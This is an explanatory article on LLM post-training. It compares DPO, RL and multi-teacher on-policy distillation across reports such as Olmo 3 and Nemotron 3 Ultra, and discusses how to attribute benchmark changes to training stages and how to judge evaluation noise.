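Olmo 3's SFT data came largely from Qwen and DeepSeek models, whose answers differ a lot from what its base model would write. Lambert thinks SFT on such data leaves rough edges that DPO then smooths out. If he is right, DPO should help less when developers generate SFT data with their own models, because there are fewer rough edges to remove. Neither speaker cites an experiment that tests this.

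Timbers suspects that fashion explains part of the change, and that developers did not run full ablations before dropping older stages. His example is Nemotron 3 Super, which gained a lot from a stage of RL on human preferences, another technique that has gone out of fashion. This is evidence that preference data are still useful, although it doesn't show that DPO is the best way to use them. In controlled runs by Lanchantin and colleagues, DPO on fresh answers matched GRPO in mathematics, so those results also give no reason to think the DPO loss itself is inferior. Lambert jokes that people who use DPO "will be looked down upon", but he still recommends it to teams building a recipe from scratch with little compute. He adds that some large laboratories may use such methods without reporting it.

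### Many specialists, one student

A general assistant needs skills in many domains, but when one RL run mixes mathematics, coding and tool use, a gain in one domain can lower scores in another. Developers call this the see-saw effect. If they instead train the domains one after another, later stages can erode earlier gains. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a model with 550 billion weights, notes that mixing more domains in a batch also leaves fewer examples from each, which weakens each domain's signal.

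DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) was an intermediate step. DeepSeek trained six specialists with RL, ran SFT on their answers to combine them, and finished with one mixed GRPO run. A month later, Xiaomi described a different way to combine specialists in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) and named it multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). It has three stages:

1. SFT on a broad mixture of data produces a general model.
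2. Separate training runs, mostly RL, turn this model into specialists, one per domain.
3. The general model, now the student, answers prompts from all domains. On each answer, training moves its token probabilities towards those of the specialist for that domain.

For a student π and a teacher π_T, the third stage minimises

average of Σ_t KL( π(·|x, y_<t) ‖ π_T(·|x, y_<t) ),

where the student writes the answers y and the sum runs over the positions in each answer. With the student in first place, this is called the reverse KL divergence. It is large when the student gives a high probability to tokens that the teacher considers unlikely. SFT on the teacher's answers minimises the divergence in the other direction, which is large when the student gives a low probability to tokens that the teacher would write.

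Many developers estimate the reverse KL from the sampled tokens alone and reuse their RL programs. The only change is that each token gets its own advantage,

A_t = log π_T(y_t|x, y_<t) − log π(y_t|x, y_<t).

Suppose the student writes "24 − 15 = 9, and 9 + 8 = 18" for the problem with the baker's rolls. The student gave the correct "9" after the first equals sign a probability of 0.90 and the teacher gave it 0.95, so its advantage is +0.05. The student gave "18" a probability of 0.30 and the teacher gave it 0.01, so its advantage is −3.4. GRPO would push both tokens down equally. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes the method as sampling like RL but with a signal as dense as SFT's.

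The teacher's probabilities don't depend on whether the answer is correct, so pure distillation passes on the teacher's mistakes too. By default, Xiaomi adds a second advantage based on ordinary rewards. *Motif 3* (2026) describes distilling seven specialists into one model with all such rewards switched off. Two checkpoints "after MOPD" may therefore differ in whether the stage included RL on rewards.

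On the 2025 AIME problems, MiMo-V2-Flash improved from 89.3 to 94.1 during MOPD, slightly above its teacher's 93.9. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, it rose from 42.5 to 45.4 but stayed below its teacher's 51.7. In creative writing it fell from 90.1 to 86.2. Its teacher there was its own starting checkpoint, so matching the teacher would have kept the score unchanged, and training on the other domains probably hurt its writing somewhat.

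DeepSeek used more than ten teachers for its next model. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), distillation entirely replaced the mixed RL stage, and DeepSeek used RL only to train the specialists. DeepSeek compares the student's and teacher's probabilities over the whole vocabulary at each position, because it found estimates from single sampled tokens noisy and often unstable. In NVIDIA's preliminary tests for Nemotron 3 Ultra, however, matching more of the teacher's distribution did not help, and it did worse than sampled tokens on some agent tasks.

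NVIDIA also keeps a mixed RL stage before distillation and distils twice. After the first round, it trains additional teachers from the improved student and distils them together with teachers from the first round. The software engineering teacher starts from the base model, the office work teacher from the SFT checkpoint, and the instruction-following teacher from the checkpoint after RL.

This variety made distillation harder because teachers with their own SFT data reason in their own styles, and a teacher's probabilities are less informative about text it would rarely write. NVIDIA therefore gave the student a short "warm-up" of SFT on the teachers' data before distillation. The student's BrowseComp score rose from 31.0 to 44.4 with the warm-up, but only to 33.0 without it.

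A controlled test in *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also supports this. They replaced the mathematics teacher, a specialist made from the student, with the much larger and stronger Qwen3-235B-A22B. The student started at 54.5 on the 2026 AIME problems. It reached 65.3 with its own specialist as teacher but fell to 51.6 with the large model. When they used the teacher's 64 most probable tokens at each position instead of the sampled token, training with the large model collapsed and the score fell to 0.4. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) notes that the teachers in these recipes are usually no larger than the student and are better because they are specialised.

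### Does on-policy distillation beat the alternatives?

Ma and colleagues compared MOPD with the older ways of combining skills, starting each from the same SFT checkpoint of Qwen3-30B-A3B. They trained specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. The table gives the percentage of each specialist's gain that the combined model achieved, where 0 is the SFT checkpoint's score and 100 is the specialist's.

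| Method | Mathematics | Instructions | Software | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed RL on all domains at once | 89 | 91 | 84 | 88 |
| Cascaded RL, one domain after another | 57 | 98 | 78 | 78 |
| SFT on the specialists' answers | 81 | 101 | 65 | 82 |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 40 | 33 | 25 | 33 |
| Adding up the specialists' weight changes | 73 | 100 | 84 | 86 |
| MOPD | 91 | 95 | 95 | 94 |

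The cascade trained instruction following first, then mathematics, then software engineering, and its mathematics score fell during the last stage. MOPD has the best average and the most even results, but its lead over mixed RL is uncertain. Most of the lead comes from software engineering, where MOPD scored 50.4 on SWE-bench Verified and mixed RL scored 48.8. That is a difference of eight tasks out of 500, and Ma and colleagues ran each task only once.

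They also report that MOPD needs far fewer samples than mixed RL. It came close to the specialist's level after about 25,000 samples in instruction following and 30,000 in software engineering, while mixed RL needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each domain. The MOPD figures leave out the samples used to train the specialists with RL, about 150,000 to 175,000 each. The practical advantage is that teams can train the specialists in parallel, and a failed run in one domain doesn't force the others to start again.

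Timbers said in June that he did not know how much better on-policy distillation is than SFT on the specialists' answers. In the table, on-policy distillation leads by 12 points. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) finds a much smaller gap. When the teachers were specialised versions of the student, four distillation methods, including SFT, scored within 4.6 percentage points of one another for every student tested. MOPD was only slightly better at preserving skills outside the training domains. With larger teachers, SFT recovered more of the trained skills than MOPD but lost more of the student's other skills. So the choice may depend on how much a developer cares about skills that no teacher covers.

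Some strong models don't use MOPD. Interconnects describes Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) as SFT on text followed by joint RL on text and images, and doesn't mention MOPD. Moonshot seems to have adopted it for the next model, since *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists Kimi K3 among the models that use it.

Microsoft used a different order for MAI-Thinking-1, with RL both before and after SFT. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) states the principle that a model should learn its capabilities rather than inherit them from another model. RL therefore starts without any earlier training on reasoning examples and produces three specialists, one for science and mathematics, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. According to *Microsoft strikes out on its own*, the team then combined the three by SFT and added a final round of RL to improve safety and style and to reduce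 unnecessary refusals. A checkpoint taken just before SFT in this recipe has already been through thousands of RL steps.

### Comparing checkpoints when a student has many teachers

In Tülu 3, each stage turns one checkpoint into the next, so the checkpoints form a single chain. Nemotron 3 Ultra has no such chain. A difference between its checkpoints before and after MOPD can come from the SFT data of any teacher, from that teacher's RL, from the warm-up, or from the distillation itself. NVIDIA's report therefore compares the student with its teachers as well as with its earlier self. It defines the recovery rate as

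recovery = (student after MOPD − student before MOPD) / (teacher − student before MOPD).

On SWE-bench Verified, the student scored 65.8 before MOPD and 71.7 after the second round, and the teacher scored 72.5. The student therefore recovered 5.9 points of the 6.7-point gap, or 88%. The table also includes Terminal Bench (tasks on a computer's command line), GDPval (professional office work) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions).

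| Benchmark | Before MOPD | After MOPD | Teacher | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 88% |
| Terminal Bench 2.0 | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 173% |
| GDPval | 28.9 | 46.7 | 49.5 | 86% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 17% |

A rate above 100% means the student outperformed the teacher. NVIDIA suggests that skills from the office-work teacher helped on Terminal Bench, especially in data science tasks. It attributes the low rate on Humanity's Last Exam to the reasoning teacher's advantage coming partly from SFT on answers by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The student rarely writes such solutions, so the teacher has little chance to reward them.

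The recovery rate reflects both distillation and the extra SFT in the warm-up, because NVIDIA measures it from the checkpoint before that stage. Without the warm-up, the student reached only 35.3 on GDPval, a recovery rate of 31% instead of 86%.

The recovery rate also becomes unstable when the teacher is barely better than the student. For one pair of models in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026), the gap is 1.4 points, so a change of 0.7 points in the student's score moves the recovery by 50 percentage points. Averages over several domains can hide a failure in one of them. In *P²-MOPD* (2026), the worst domain for ordinary MOPD on a 1.7B model was medicine. The student started from a merge of the teachers' weights with a recovery of 44% in that domain, and distillation lowered it to 32%.

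Recipes published since August 2026 have made "the distillation stage" an even looser term:

- **Teachers.** In *Micius-Flash* (2026), a model for semiconductor engineering, all four teachers come from SFT. In the *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), the four teachers come from RL. The developers chose to distil them partly because training one domain after another could make the result depend on the order.
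- **Starting point.** *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) merges the weights of six specialists first and begins distillation from there. It reports a recovery of 97.0%, against 79.8% for the best earlier method.
- **What follows.** *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026) adds mixed RL after distillation, because the teachers limit what a student can learn by matching them. There is a possible cost to this order. In the experiments of *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026), distillation with reverse KL gave more accurate students than forward KL but less varied answers, which left later RL less to explore.
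- **Length.** The developers of *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) found that some benchmark scores peak within a few steps of distillation and then decline. They distilled specialists into Super but not into Lightning.

A named stage may also have had almost no effect. *Think Twice* (2026), the report on the Metis-1.6 model, states that the final distillation stage was a single training step at a tenth of the intended learning rate. The developers still credit that stage with raising the model's score on a mathematics competition from 12.12% to 21.21%. Those percentages match 4 and 7 correct answers out of 33, so chance could easily explain the difference.

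If outsiders had the teachers, they could separate these influences much better by repeating the distillation without one teacher, or without the warm-up, and seeing which scores change. On Interconnects, Lambert urged NVIDIA to release some of the Nemotron teachers for this kind of research.

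## When can a difference between two checkpoints be credited to one stage?

If a developer trained one checkpoint directly from another, the difference between them is the effect of everything that happened in between. In the Olmo 3 lines, that is a complete stage, which consists of an algorithm, a dataset, many settings and a certain amount of training. Comparing two neighbouring checkpoints measures what the whole stage did to that particular model. To credit the difference to the algorithm, or to predict what the stage would do at another point in the sequence, researchers have to train further models that differ in one chosen respect.

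### Gains and losses in the released scores

The table gives the score changes that Ettinger and colleagues report for the four Olmo 3 lines. The first number in each cell is the change during DPO and the second is the change during RL (for Think 32B, up to step 750). LiveCodeBench tests programming. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs. PopQA tests knowledge of little-known people and things.

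| Benchmark | Think 7B | Think 32B | Instruct 7B | Instruct 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | +7.3, +0.1 | +6.1, +1.6 | −1.2, +10.7 | +14.2, +5.1 |
| AIME 2025 | +5.1, +1.9 | +4.5, +1.8 | +13.2, +12.1 | +15.1, +34.6 |
| IFEval | −2.0, +12.3 | −3.3, +8.4 | +0.3, +3.6 | −0.4, +1.5 |
| AlpacaEval | +6.7, +1.5 | +9.5, −4.4 | +21.5, −2.4 | +27.5, −9.9 |
| PopQA | +3.9, −1.0 | +3.9, −5.1 | +4.2, −6.6 | +4.8, −3.5 |

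In the Think 32B line, LiveCodeBench rose from 75.8 to 81.9 during DPO and to 83.5 during RL. IFEval fell from 83.9 to 80.6 during DPO, then rose to 89.0 during RL. A comparison of only the SFT checkpoint and the final model would show a 5.1-point gain on IFEval but not the loss during DPO. The size of that loss is uncertain, because a separate summary in the same report lists the SFT and DPO scores as 83.7 and 82.3.

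PopQA scores rose by about 4 points during DPO and fell during RL in all four model lines. This makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that the algorithms caused the changes, because the four lines also share much of their data. LiveCodeBench gains were less consistent across lines. The 7B Think model made almost all of its gain during DPO, while the 7B Instruct model made all of its gain during RL, although both come from the same base model.

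Developers often read the scores of successive checkpoints as a record of what each stage contributed. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) write that progress across checkpoints highlights "the contribution of each stage". Their 8B model averaged 60.6 after SFT, 64.7 after DPO and 65.1 after RLVR, while their 70B model averaged 72.6, 76.2 and 76.2. RLVR had little effect on the 70B average partly because it hardly changed the model. The KL divergence from the starting model stayed well below 1 throughout the run, which Lambert and colleagues attribute to a lower learning rate.

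Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, are more careful with a similar sequence. They gave the OLMo 2 7B checkpoints prompts that pair names with items, then asked which item belongs to one of the names. The base model failed 194 of 400 trials, the SFT checkpoint 58, the DPO checkpoint 49 and the final model 48. Almost all of the improvement came during SFT, but they call these differences "observational contrasts" that do not isolate the effect of a training objective.

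### What else changes between stages

The Think 32B line shows how many things a developer changes at once in moving from one stage to the next.

| | SFT | DPO | RL, up to step 750 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 2.25 million answers, two passes | 200,000 pairs, one pass | About 105,000 prompts, 128 per step |
| Source of answers | Mostly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B | The model itself |
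| Share of prompts with checkable instructions | 16% | 11% | 29% |
| Length limit in tokens | 32,000 | 8,000 | 32,000 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 and 0.00005 (two runs, merged) | 0.00000007 | 0.000002 |
| Time | 36 hours on 256 GPUs per run | About 18 hours on 64 GPUs per run | About 5 days on 224 GPUs |

Each stage also starts from a different checkpoint, the one the previous stage produced. DPO had lowered the IFEval score just before RL began, so there was more to regain.

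For example, the IFEval score rose 8.4 points during RL, but that stage trained the tested skill directly. Nearly a third of the RL prompts contain up to five checkable constraints each, taken from IFEval itself and from a training set for IFBench, a related benchmark. An answer earns a reward of 1 only if it meets every constraint in its prompt.

SFT can also raise IFEval scores greatly if the data are aimed at the benchmark. In one of the Olmo team's tests of SFT data, a model trained on a basic mixture of 100,000 examples scored 35.7. Adding up to 100,000 instruction-following examples raised the score to 70.4. So the RL data may explain much of the later gain. To find out what RL itself contributed, the team would have to run SFT from the DPO checkpoint on correct answers to the same prompts.

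### What a stage effect is

Let Y(c) be the score of checkpoint c, and S(c) the checkpoint that results from applying stage S to it. The effect of adding the stage is

E(S | c) = Y(S(c)) − Y(c).

The part after the bar matters, because the same stage can have a different effect on another checkpoint. Researchers can also compare the stage with a substitute, S′:

E(S versus S′ | c) = Y(S(c)) − Y(S′(c)).

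Comparing the released SFT and DPO checkpoints measures the first kind of effect for the DPO stage as Ai2 ran it. The baseline is the SFT checkpoint with no further training, so the measured effect includes changes that almost any further training would have produced.

Ettinger and colleagues trained an intermediate 7B Instruct model twice, once from the base model and once from the Think SFT checkpoint. Adding the Think SFT stage raised the average score by 3.3 points, from 44.5 to 47.8. The gain was 4.9 points on a programming test and only 0.1 on AlpacaEval. But the second model had also received about 45 billion more tokens of SFT, so the gain can't be credited to long reasoning specifically. The same amount of SFT on short answers might have helped as well.

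Each question about a stage therefore needs its own experiment:

| Question | Design | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| What does the stage do to this checkpoint? | Branching: copy the checkpoint and train only one of the copies | All earlier training |
| What do its data contribute? | A substitute stage with other data | Starting checkpoint and algorithm |
| What does its algorithm contribute? | A substitute stage with another algorithm | Starting checkpoint and, as far as possible, data |
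| Does its effect depend on another stage? | Factorial experiment: every combination of the two stages, including neither | Starting checkpoint and both recipes |
| Does the order matter? | Swapped order | Starting checkpoint and both recipes |
| Does the amount of training matter? | More steps of the same run | Everything except the number of steps |

A substitute can be very similar to the stage it replaces. For an RL stage, it can be the same run with random rewards. Comparing the two runs shows how much of the gain depends on the rewards being correct.

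### Same start and algorithm, different data

While developing the Instruct models, the Olmo team ran DPO from one SFT checkpoint with several sets of preference pairs and averaged the scores across nine benchmarks.

| Preference pairs | Average | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 51.9 | 17.9 | 83.2 |
| Older pairs made for OLMo 2 | 55.5 | 12.7 | 84.5 |
| New pairs from stronger models, ranked by GPT-4.1 | 55.4 | 14.7 | 80.8 |
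| The same, with weak models always included | 56.3 | 18.2 | 81.9 |
| The same, with the worst answer as the rejected one | 57.4 | 19.1 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3 32B preferred to Qwen3 0.6B | 57.6 | 22.0 | 78.6 |
| Both kinds of new pairs combined | 60.4 | 21.1 | 83.0 |

DPO added between 3.5 and 8.5 points to the average, depending on the preference pairs. It lowered LiveCodeBench scores by 5.2 points with the older pairs but raised them by 4.1 with the Qwen pairs, while IFEval scores rose with the older pairs and fell with the Qwen pairs. The effect of DPO on coding therefore depends on the pairs used, even for one starting checkpoint.

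The IFEval losses in the Think lines probably come from the preference pairs, not from DPO itself. The Think models received only Qwen pairs, and Qwen pairs lowered IFEval here too. In Tülu 3, where the preference data included pairs made specifically for instruction following, the 8B model's IFEval score rose from 72.8 to 81.1 during DPO.

The Olmo team first tried to modernise the older preference-data pipeline by using stronger models to write the answers and a stronger judge to rank them. Contrary to the team's expectation, the average score did not improve. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that nearly all the answers were now good, which left little contrast between the preferred and the rejected one. They then deliberately made the rejected answers worse by taking two of the four answers to each prompt from weaker or older models and using the worst of the four as the rejected answer.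 These two changes raised the average by 2 points.

### Delta learning

The idea behind this, called delta learning, is that the value of a preference pair depends mainly on the difference in quality (the delta) between its two answers, and much less on how good either answer is. A model can then learn from a preferred answer no better than what it would have written itself.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) tested the effect of a known stage's data by replacing it. It ran DPO on the 8B Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint with pairs written by small models, then compared the result with Ai2's own DPO checkpoint, which had the same starting point. Ai2 had used strong models to obtain much better preferred answers. When the preferred answers came from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the small-model pairs still gave an average score 0.4 points higher than Ai2's pairs. When they came from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct,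 the score on GSM8K word problems rose by 5.5 points, although that model is worse at GSM8K than the model being trained.

Between the released Tülu 3 checkpoints, the 8B model gained 4.1 points during DPO. The preferred answers used in that stage came from strong models, but strong answers were not necessary for the gain, since weak answers produced a similar one.

Ettinger and colleagues tested delta learning differently, keeping the preferred answers the same and changing the algorithm. They started from a development version of the 7B Think SFT checkpoint. They trained one copy with more SFT on the preferred answers, which came from Qwen3 32B. They trained another with DPO on the same answers, each paired with a worse one from Qwen3 0.6B.

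| Model | Average of ten | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (wrote the preferred answers) | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (wrote the rejected answers) | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 |
| SFT checkpoint | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| After more SFT on the preferred answers | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| After DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

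More SFT on these answers lowered all ten scores, even though the model that wrote them scores 13 points higher on average than the model trained on them. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the answers were weaker training material than those the checkpoint had already seen in SFT. DPO with the same answers produced a gain of 2.6 points.

A plausible explanation is that the DPO gradient partly cancels out whatever the two answers have in common, whereas SFT also passes on the preferred answer's phrasing and mistakes. Two Qwen3 models probably share many habits of style, so the DPO gradient mostly reflects what the larger model does differently, and some of that is better reasoning.

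The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the DPO loss. Only the DPO copy was trained on the rejected answers. The two algorithms also need very different settings. The released 7B Think model was trained with a learning rate 625 times higher in SFT than in DPO, so the damage from continued SFT may depend partly on how far that run moved the weights. But the experiment does rule out the simplest explanation of the DPO stage, that the model improves just by imitating a stronger one.

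### Same prompts, different algorithm

For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues trained a reward model on a set of preference pairs, ran PPO against it on the same prompts, and compared the result with a model trained with DPO on those pairs. PPO's average scores were slightly lower. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took 4 hours on one. They trained the reward model only once, without tuning it, and consider it entirely possible that PPO would improve with more work.

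The data also differed somewhat in this comparison, because DPO used the stored answers and PPO used answers sampled from its own model during training. Researchers can keep the prompts fixed, but they can't fix the answers for an online algorithm, because generating them is part of the method.

Unequal tuning can also determine which algorithm scores best. In the team's earlier test, length-normalised DPO came out best, but it was run with six settings, PPO with two and standard DPO with only one. The median score of the six runs was about 55.5, the same as the better of the two PPO runs. The test shows that length-normalised DPO can do well when tuned, but it provides little evidence of how the other algorithms would have done with as many attempts.

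### DPO and RLVR in a two-by-two experiment

To see how DPO and RLVR work together, Ettinger and colleagues trained the 7B Think SFT checkpoint with DPO alone, with RLVR alone, and with both in sequence. Both RLVR runs lasted 1,000 steps. Including the SFT checkpoint, this makes four models.

The interaction measures how much the effect of one stage depends on the other:

I = Y(DPO, then RLVR) − Y(DPO) − Y(RLVR) + Y(SFT).

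The interaction, I, also equals RLVR's effect after DPO minus its effect directly after SFT. It is zero if the effects of DPO and RLVR add up. On average, RLVR added 71.9 − 70.1 = 1.8 points after SFT and 74.1 − 72.7 = 1.4 points after DPO, so the interaction is −0.4 points. The table also shows five of the ten benchmarks, including GPQA (very hard science questions) and BigBenchHard (reasoning tasks).

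| | SFT | With DPO | With RLVR | With DPO, then RLVR | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten | 70.1 | 72.7 | 71.9 | 74.1 | −0.4 |
| GPQA | 45.8 | 48.6 | 42.7 | 50.2 | +4.7 |
| BigBenchHard | 84.1 | 83.7 | 83.2 | 86.8 | +4.0 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 82.8 | 82.3 | +1.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 62.4 | 64.2 | −3.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 70.7 | 73.4 | −4.6 |

DPO and RLVR interact on individual benchmarks, but these interactions nearly cancel in the average, which makes the two stages look almost independent. The interactions range from −4.6 to +4.7 points, with a typical absolute size of 2.5. On LiveCodeBench, RLVR raised the score by 2.9 points after SFT but lowered it by 1.7 after DPO. On GPQA, it lowered the score by 3.1 points after SFT but raised it by 1.6 after DPO.

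The GPQA difference may not exceed chance, because each model in the experiment had only one evaluation run and GPQA is the noisiest benchmark in the suite. In the released 7B Think model, by contrast, 1,400 steps of RL after DPO lowered the GPQA score from 48.6 to 46.2, averaged over three evaluation runs. If this change replaces the corresponding figure from the experiment, RLVR lowers GPQA after both starting points and most of the interaction disappears.

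The credit in this experiment can be divided in more than one way. Both stages together raised the average score by 4.0 points. If credit follows the order of training, DPO gets 2.6 points and RLVR gets 1.4. But RLVR on its own added 1.8, which leaves 2.2 for DPO. A common compromise is to use main effects, which average each stage's effect with and without the other. This gives 2.4 for DPO and 1.6 for RLVR. Main effects work well for the average score because the interaction is small, but for LiveCodeBench the main effect of RLVR would be +0.6, which does not describe its effect either with or without DPO.

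The two RLVR runs did not use exactly the same prompts, because the team filtered out easy ones separately for the SFT and DPO checkpoints. The DPO checkpoint solved more problems, so its run excluded some prompts that the SFT checkpoint's run included. Part of the difference between the runs' results could come from those prompts.

To check this, Ettinger and colleagues also trained the SFT checkpoint on the prompts selected with the DPO checkpoint. On AlpacaEval, AIME 2025 and Omega, a set of mathematics problems, it performed about as well as it did with its own selection, so the additional prompts seem to have made little difference. Only AIME 2025 is among the ten benchmarks of the main experiment, so the check doesn't directly cover GPQA or LiveCodeBench.

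Filtering the prompts separately for each candidate gives a realistic comparison for a developer choosing which checkpoint to start RL from, since the developer would filter them that way anyway. But it is a flaw if the goal is to measure how the starting weights alone affect RL, which requires identical prompts.

The effect of the starting point differed across the same three benchmarks. On AlpacaEval, RL brought no improvement, and the DPO start kept its lead. On Omega, which RL targets directly, both starts ended at about the same level. On AIME 2025, the SFT start almost caught up. In the ten-benchmark experiment, the SFT start finished ahead after RL on IFEval and on a set of logic puzzles, by only 0.5 and 0.2 points, although Ettinger and colleagues conclude that it never did.

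Lambert and colleagues had run a similar test for Tülu 3, because they regarded the ability of the starting model as "a confounding factor". They used RLVR on GSM8K to train both an SFT checkpoint and a DPO checkpoint made from it. Both reached the same reward on the training problems, but the SFT model moved further from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence. Despite the equal training rewards, starting from the stronger model usually gave better results on the test problems.

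### More steps of the same run

The two versions of Think 32B give the cleanest comparison among the released Olmo 3 checkpoints because they come from one RL run, with the same algorithm, prompts and starting checkpoint.

| Benchmark | DPO checkpoint | 750 RL steps (Olmo 3) | 2,300 RL steps (Olmo 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| IFEval | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
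| Safety | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

The effect of RL on this model depends on the number of training steps, so a claim about that effect is incomplete without the step count. At step 750, RL appears to matter less than DPO for AIME 2025, with a gain of 1.8 points against 4.5. By step 2,300, RL's gain is 7.4 points, more than DPO's. Most of the improvement in safety also came after step 750. LiveCodeBench scores had stopped improving by then, while AlpacaEval scores kept falling until they were back at the SFT checkpoint's 69.1.

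Longer training also meant more repetition. With 128 prompts per step, the first 750 steps used about 96,000 prompts, slightly less than one pass through the RL dataset. By step 2,300, training had used about 294,000, or almost three passes. The later gains could come from further updates of any kind or from seeing the same problems again, and this comparison can't separate the two.

Because the learning rate stayed constant during RL, the checkpoint at step 750 is what a run planned for 750 steps would have produced, apart from random variation. This isn't true of the DPO stage, where the learning rate fell steadily towards zero. Halfway through a DPO run, the learning rate is still high, whereas a run of half the length would have ended with a learning rate near zero. Researchers therefore need a separate run for each length of DPO they want to study.

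The Olmo team varied the amount of preference data for the Instruct model and found that scores on different benchmarks peak at different amounts. Scores on AlpacaEval and the logic puzzles rose up to about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, after which more data either didn't help or lowered them. AIME 2024 scores were still rising at that point. The team tuned the number of pairs, so the released DPO checkpoints reflect a compromise between benchmarks.

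Comparing the same stage across models is also risky, because a larger gain in one model may reflect more training. The RL stage had 1,400 steps for Think 7B and 450 for Instruct 7B, both with 64 prompts per step. Think 32B had 750 steps with 128 prompts per step.

### Why effects need not add up

Two stages often repair the same weaknesses. Suppose a model fails 40 of 100 problems, and DPO alone would fix 10 of them. RL alone would also fix 10, 6 of which DPO would also fix. Together the two stages fix 14 problems instead of 20, an interaction of −6, and whichever stage comes first gets credit for the shared 6. Such overlap may explain the results on AIME 2025, where DPO and RLVR each raised the score to between 62 and 63 and the combination reached only 64.2.

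The scale used to measure scores can also produce an interaction. Suppose each of two stages doubles a model's odds of solving a problem (the ratio of successes to failures). Starting from 60%, the odds are 1.5. One stage raises them to 3, which is 75%, and both raise them to 6, which is about 86%. The first stage adds 15 points and the second only 11, even though each doubles the odds. The interaction is about −4 in percentage points but zero in log-odds. Near the top of a benchmark, a shrinking gain is therefore weak evidence that a later stage has become less effective.

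An earlier stage can also make a later one more effective, as SFT does when it gives GRPO some successes to learn from. With eight attempts per group and a success rate of 1%, about 8% of groups contain a success. If SFT raises the success rate to 10%, 57% of groups do. A modest gain during SFT then leads to a much larger one during RL, and anyone comparing the released scores would credit that larger gain entirely to RL.

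The order of the stages matters because later stages can undo earlier ones, as when the 7B model lost about 50 points on AIME 2025 during Instruct SFT. If the team had used the same data and algorithm but trained on the short Instruct answers before the long reasoning, the final score would very probably have been much higher, though the model would also have been a different product.

The two-by-two experiment can't reveal an effect of order, because DPO always came before RLVR in the combined model. That would take a fifth model, trained with RLVR first and DPO second. The effect of order is then

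Y(RLVR, then DPO) − Y(DPO, then RLVR).

The same design works for values and habits as well as test scores. Order can even matter within a stage. In preliminary tests for the Instruct models, the Olmo team began RL with mathematics alone and then switched to a mixture without mathematics. This order gave worse results than mixing everything from the start.

The number of models needed grows quickly with the number of stages. A factorial experiment needs four models for two stages, eight for three and sixteen for four. If the order of the stages also varies, the totals rise to five, sixteen and sixty-five. Repeating runs to see how much the results vary by chance requires still more models.

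## How large must a difference be to stand out from noise?

The size of the difference needed depends on the benchmark and on what the difference is meant to show. If a developer tests two Olmo 3 checkpoints once each on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, a gap of more than 0.6 points is probably not due to chance. On GPQA, the gap has to exceed about 4 points. Both thresholds account only for randomness in sampling the models' answers. Using different test questions or repeating the training could change the gap by much more.

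### Four sources of variation

A benchmark has a limited number of questions, and another set of the same kind would give a somewhat different score. Sampled answers vary between attempts, and the hardware adds small numerical differences. The checkpoint itself also depends partly on chance, because the same training run with another random seed (the number that starts a program's random choices) would have produced different weights. In the GRPO runs of *WinDOM* (2026), a study of models that operate graphical interfaces, the seed determined which 8,000 prompts the run used, their order and the answers the model sampled.

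The numerical differences arise because computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions matters. In ordinary double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The order may vary with the type of GPU and how many requests it is processing at once. This changes the token probabilities only slightly, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model writes and everything that follows. Even a temperature of zero therefore doesn't guarantee identical answers.

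| Source | Visible when one checkpoint repeats the same test? | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | No | From the spread of scores across questions |
| Sampled answers | Yes | Several answers per question |
| Numerical differences | Only as far as hardware, software or batching changes between runs | The same test on other machines |
| Training seed | No | Further training runs |

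Repeating a test on the same questions doesn't show how much the scores would change on different ones. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example with 100 true-or-false questions, of which one model answers 50 correctly and another 52. Each model always gives the same answer to the same question, so repeating the test would return 50 and 52 every time. But on another 100 questions, each count could easily change by 5, so the second model isn't reliably better. A plot of scores during training has the same limitation, since every point on it comes from the same questions.

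### Standard errors and paired differences

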